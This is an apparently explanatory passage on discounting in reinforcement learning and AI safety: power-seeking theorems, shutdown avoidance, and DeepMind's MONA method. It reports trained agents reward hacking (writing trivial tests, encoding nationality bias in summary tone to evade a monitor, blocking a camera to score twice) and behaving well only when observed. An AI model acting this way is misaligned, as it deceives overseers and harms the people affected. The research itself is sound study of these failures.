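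People often cooperate early in games of known length because they don't follow the argument all the way back to the first round, but cooperation falls close to zero in the last round. Dal Bó and Fréchette describe an experiment by Reuben and Suetens in which people made separate choices depending on whether the round was the last. People defected more when it was, and few then repaid a partner's cooperation. In another experiment, people who gave more money to a stranger were also more likely to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, but only in games where self-interest couldn't support cooperation. Cooperation is therefore weak evidence of generosity when patience gives everyone a reason to cooperate.

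When Zhu and colleagues told the language models that the game would last exactly 36 rounds, the reasoning models donated at most 2% of the time, even with public messages. GPT-4o Mini still donated 96% of the time, although it did badly on the test of secrecy. An agent's behaviour in one of these tests is therefore a poor guide to its behaviour in another.

Patient agents are also harder to test, because even a slight suspicion that someone is watching makes them behave well. With the courier firms' rewards, believing there is just over a 1% chance of being watched is enough at γ = 0.99, and about a 0.1% chance is enough at γ = 0.999. A more patient agent is harder to convince that a breach would stay secret, so its good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence that it respects the constraint.

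## Training agents to look less far ahead

A patient agent gives up more now for later reward, and it may behave well under observation only to protect that reward. One proposed remedy is to train agents to look less far ahead, or even to be myopic (γ = 0).

With steps of one minute, a myopic delivery robot won't accept the scrape from the hedge for the sake of later deliveries. It also gains nothing by disabling the garden's camera today to cross unseen tomorrow. It may be able to predict the benefits of such a plan, but its score doesn't include them. A smaller penalty also deters it. A violation can gain at most one step's reward, so the general bound of R/(1−γ) falls to R.

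Myopia doesn't prevent harm that is rewarded immediately. The robot would snatch a parcel from a passer-by if that earned it 1 unit of reward in the same minute, regardless of any penalty a minute later. It would also break an agreement for an immediate reward, even if its partner was certain to retaliate the next day.

The reward an agent gets "at once" depends on the length of a step. If the robot chose its route once an hour, it would earn 8 units in a single step by going through the garden and 6 by taking the road, so even at γ = 0 it would go through the hedge.

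### How power depends on γ

A more general argument for shorter horizons, beyond preventing particular short cuts, is that an agent with almost any goal seems to have a reason to stay switched on and keep its options open if it counts distant rewards. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned this idea into theorems about finite Markov decision processes. They define an agent's power in a state as the best return it could get from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. They exclude the reward for the current state and multiply by (1−γ)/γ so that power stays finite as γ approaches 1.

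Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state forever has a power of 1/2, the average of that number. An agent that can choose which of two states to stay in has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

The proofs work by swapping rewards. If a reward function makes shutting down the best choice, swapping the shutdown state's reward with that of a state the agent could reach by staying on makes staying on the best choice. There is one shutdown state and usually many others to swap it with, so most rearrangements of the rewards favour staying on, which is what "most reward functions" means in these theorems.

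In a small example of how γ matters, an agent can either shut down for good or walk along a corridor of k steps to nine rooms and stay in any of them forever. Every state, including shutdown and each step of the corridor, has a random reward between 0 and 1. The corridor's rewards average 0.5 and carry 1 − γᵏ of the total weight, while the best room's reward averages 0.9 and carries the remaining γᵏ. The probability that staying on is better than shutting down is therefore 0.5 + 0.4γᵏ.

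| γ | Corridor of 1 step | Corridor of 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 86% | 50% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 65% |
| 0.999 | 90% | 86% |
| Approaching 1 | 90% | 90% |

A myopic agent compares only the next two states, so it is as likely to shut down as to stay on. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) shows more generally that optimal policies are greedy in this way when the discount factor γ is close enough to 0. As γ rises, later options begin to affect the agent's choice.

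Turner and colleagues prove some of their results for every γ, but those results apply only when one choice offers an exact copy of the other's options, with the states relabelled. They describe such symmetries as hard to satisfy. Their broader result, that optimal agents tend to avoid shutdown, covers many more environments, but only for agents that maximise average reward, the limit as γ approaches 1. In Pac-Man, for instance, a player caught by a ghost is stuck on the "game over" screen, while a surviving player can reach thousands of other outcomes. Turner and colleagues also conjecture that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

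The action that leads to more power is also not always the one most likely to be optimal. In one of their examples, the action that leads to more power (0.75 compared with 0.67) is the best choice for only a third of random reward functions.

### From theorems to trained systems

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) objects that designers don't choose a reward by shuffling numbers among states. He gives the example of a choice between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Swapping the two values would make him a robber. Adding blackmail and murder as options creates more swaps that would make him a criminal, but it doesn't make him any more likely to be one. Turner and colleagues accept that designers try to specify good rewards, but reply that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful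 power-seeking.

Thorstad also imagines a designer who replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it does only harmless things, like counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there. In the corridor example, splitting shutdown into nine such states would cut the 90% in the bottom row to 50%. Designers might then be able to remove the danger by offering Dreamland. Alternatively, a sensible agent might value all of Dreamland's states about equally, in which case counting states is a poor way to predict what agents do.

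Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to account for training in the argument. Training often doesn't fully determine an agent's goal. In the video game CoinRun, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so the goals "reach the coin" and "reach the end" fitted the agent's experience equally well. When testers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

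They consider an agent in a new situation from which it can't return to any state it visited in training. Rearranging the rewards of unseen states doesn't affect how well a goal fits the training, so the swapping argument applies to all the goals that fit. If the agent can revisit n states often enough that the discounted number of visits exceeds 1, at least n/(n+1) of those goals favour avoiding shutdown. If the agent needs 10 steps to reach a state and can then stay there, γ must be above about 0.82 to meet this condition, and if it needs 100 steps, above about 0.966.

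The result assumes that the agent learns a goal and that training picks this goal at random from all those that fit its training. Thorstad's first objection applies to this assumption too, because training may strongly favour some of these goals over others. He argues that a model trained on much of human knowledge is less likely than a simple game-playing agent to learn an absurd goal.

A trained agent also rarely finds the optimal policy. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that many decision procedures that aren't optimal also tend to seek power, provided that changing their targets can redirect their choices.

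In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) drops the assumption that agents maximise a discounted sum of rewards. He finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but we often can't tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing its goals. The claim is more useful for predicting what agents will do when they have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

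An agent that seeks power in this sense may still not break a constraint. As Thorstad points out, an agent that wants to save the whales also benefits from being well placed to do so. An operator might forbid the delivery robot to block its off switch. Judging by the theorems, blocking it would bring some gain under many rewards if γ is high. But the theorems don't give the size of the gain, so we can't use them to work out whether a given penalty would outweigh it.

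### Letting an overseer supply the foresight

Setting γ to 0 removes these incentives, but it also removes the robot's reason to work. The robot earns reward only in the minute when it hands over a parcel, so in every other minute, driving towards the flats scores no better than standing still.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way round this. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", and the method, from Google DeepMind, works as follows:

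1. The agent takes one action.
2. An overseer, which can be a person or another model, judges how useful the action looks for the rest of the task and gives it an approval score. The overseer doesn't wait to see what the action leads to.
3. The agent's reward for the step is the task's immediate reward plus the approval.
4. Training adjusts the agent to increase this sum and ignores everything it earns at later steps.

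In the formula Gₜ = rₜ + γ·Gₜ₊₁, an ordinary agent learns the second term from experience. MONA replaces that term with the overseer's estimate. With a perfect estimate and perfect training, the agent does as well as the best ordinary agent. If the estimate instead equals the return an expert would collect after the action, the agent does at least as well as the expert.

Farquhar and colleagues also prove that an ordinary agent has an incentive to control every later state and reward, while a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the current state, the immediate reward and the approval. A MONA agent may still gain by misleading the overseer about its present action, but not by preparing to mislead the overseer later.

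The robot's behaviour therefore depends heavily on the overseer's values. An overseer who cares only about deliveries might approve of pushing through the hedge because it will save time later, and the myopic robot would then make the same sacrifice as a patient one. An overseer who takes the garden owner's refusal seriously would withhold approval, but the robot would still receive that judgement as a number to add to its other reward.

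### Easy tests, biased loans and a blocked camera

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three tasks. In the first, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. A second model scored the tests for correctness, but not for how thoroughly they covered the problem. The program's score was the share of those ten tests it passed, minus a small penalty for length. The researchers trained on 649 problems, kept another 500 for evaluation and ran each method ten times. They told the model to act as a bad programmer because otherwise it would have started out too good to improve.

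After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was cheating heavily. On a list-sorting problem, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. The ordinary agent earned more reward but did worse on thorough tests that the researchers had withheld. Both agents received the same kinds of feedback, but ordinary training also gave the first step credit for reward from the second, which reinforced writing easy tests.

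The second task included a constraint against discrimination. The model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application based only on the summary. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality matched the "correct" decision every time and the applicant's finances matched it only 70% of the time. A correct decision scored 1 and an incorrect one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4.

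The ordinary agent exceeded that limit. It hardly ever triggered the monitor that looked for mentions of nationality, but it described an English applicant's finances more negatively than those of an otherwise identical Welsh applicant. The MONA agent scored about as well as it could without using nationality, and changing the nationality on an application made little difference to its decisions. The victims were simulated, as in the Craftax experiments, but here the shorter horizon protected them. Looking one step further ahead was enough to make the ordinary agent discriminate, so the violation didn't depend on an infinite horizon or an especially patient agent.

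The third task took place on a grid of 4 by 4 squares with two boxes and a hole. The agent earned 1 for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 per step, for at most 50 steps. A camera ended the game when it saw a box go in, so the agent was supposed to deliver only one. But it could block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, checked the data that the original researchers had released:

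| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA | 0.0% | 99.9% |

In these runs, the ordinary agent learned to tamper with the camera in a short game without discounting (γ = 1). A lower γ might have stopped it. Suppose the honest route delivers a box at step 5 and the cheat delivers boxes at steps 12 and 18. Ignoring the small penalty per step, the honest route is worth 0.59 and the cheat 0.43 at γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.99, the honest route is worth 0.95 and the cheat 1.72. The lower γ works here only because the cheat takes longer, and as Farquhar and colleagues note, a designer won't know how many steps a cheat needs.

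They also tried horizons between one step and the full game. The agent cheated more often as the horizon grew. But when the overseer's approval was inaccurate, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the task at all.

### What MONA gives up

MONA limits the agent to plans whose value the overseer can see in advance. Move 37 baffled top Go players when AlphaGo made it, so a human overseer would probably not have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues think such a move would be difficult, if not impossible, to get with MONA. The overseer could judge actions by their results instead, but then the agent can learn to cheat again. In the loan task, the researchers had a fixed copy of the model finish each application and based the approval on the copy's decision. The agent again learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries.

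The agent can also still cheat within a single step. In the programming task, it could write a program that recognised each test and printed the expected answer. A chatbot can get a good rating for one reply by agreeing with a user who is wrong. The researchers recommend keeping steps short enough for the overseer to evaluate, and using other methods to deal with cheating within a step.

An agent's behaviour can change abruptly with its horizon. Farquhar and colleagues give a small example in which an agent that looks one step ahead gains 91 units of reward, while one that looks two steps ahead loses 91. They also warn that a short-horizon agent could take the first step of a long cheat by accident.

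They advised against using MONA on the systems of 2025, because the harm those systems could do was still limited and better monitoring could catch most cheating. They recommended it for later systems whose strategies people can't evaluate, and for special cases where even rare, well-disguised failures would be unacceptable.

MONA's results in the camera task relied on an ideal overseer, which the researchers had calculated from the correct solution. Heath replaced it with models trained on examples to predict whether an action would lead to honest play or cheating. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath's runs lasted at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work, so the agent had probably not learned enough to do the task or to cheat. Because it rarely got a box into the hole, the absence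 of cheating is poor evidence that the overseer prevents it.

### Discounting in language-model training

When developers train a language model by reinforcement learning, the length of the task may limit the model's horizon more than γ does. A training episode ends when the model gives its answer or finishes its task, so it doesn't need discounting. In Ayoub and colleagues' undiscounted comparison runs on mathematics problems, a correct answer counted in full no matter how much reasoning came before it.

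With γ = 1 within an episode, training gives a sacrifice full credit for any gain before the episode ends, but no credit for gains in later episodes. Suppose a model can give up 50 units of reward to gain 1 at every remaining step. Training will favour this if more than 50 steps remain, and discourage it if fewer remain. Moving from short tasks to long ones can therefore make larger sacrifices worthwhile, even if γ stays the same.

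The average-reward result in the power-seeking theorems assumes an endless future, so it does not apply to a model that always stops after 50 steps, even though we can write γ = 1 in both cases.

If γ is below 1, its effect depends on what counts as a step. A language model produces text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. If each token is a step, γ = 0.99 reduces a reward at the end of a 1,000-token answer to 0.004% of its value. If each turn in a conversation is a step, a reward ten turns away keeps 90% of its value with the same γ. Outsiders can't always find out which applies, or what γ is. Farquhar and colleagues, for example, say that their reinforcement learning procedure for Gemini involves proprietary details they can't share.

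### The patience a trained model shows

The discount factor in training determines how much credit an action gets for later rewards, but not directly how patient the finished model will be when asked to choose between money now and money next year. Models that learned only to predict the next token can still write coherent paragraphs, as Farquhar and colleagues point out. A model trained with a short horizon could similarly carry out long plans that it learned from human writing, so MONA removes one source of far-sighted cheating but not all of them.

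Researchers measure a language model's patience much as economists measure a person's, by having it choose between a smaller reward sooner and a larger one later. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) multiplies each reward by a weight that depends on its delay, and predicts that the model will choose whichever option has the higher result. It doesn't assume a particular formula for how the weight changes with delay, because AI systems may not discount future rewards the way people do.

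*EconEvals* (2025) has models choose between $100 now and a larger sum in one month, six months, one year or five years. It finds the annual interest rate that best fits each model's choices. For example, a model that would wait a year for anything over $110 has a rate of about 9.5% with continuous compounding. However, the prompt tells the model that it is choosing for a user, so the rate may reflect what the model considers good advice. A further test states the user's interest rate in the prompt to check whether the model can apply it.

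*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) gave models a choice between a smaller sum sooner and roughly $25, $55 or $85 later. A consistent discounter becomes more willing to wait as the extra money grows or the delay shrinks. Most of the models, including several that reason before answering, didn't follow this pattern, so no single γ seems to describe them.

Even consistent answers may not reflect a preference of the model's own. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) includes an exchange in which a model chose between 20 cents in four weeks and smaller sums sooner. Asked how it had decided, the model replied that it had no personal preferences and had estimated how impatient people usually are. A model's explanation of its own choices can be wrong, but if this one was right, the test measured the model's estimate of human impatience. A prompt describing a more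 patient person could then have changed the result, just as stating a higher γ made most of the models in the donation game more generous.
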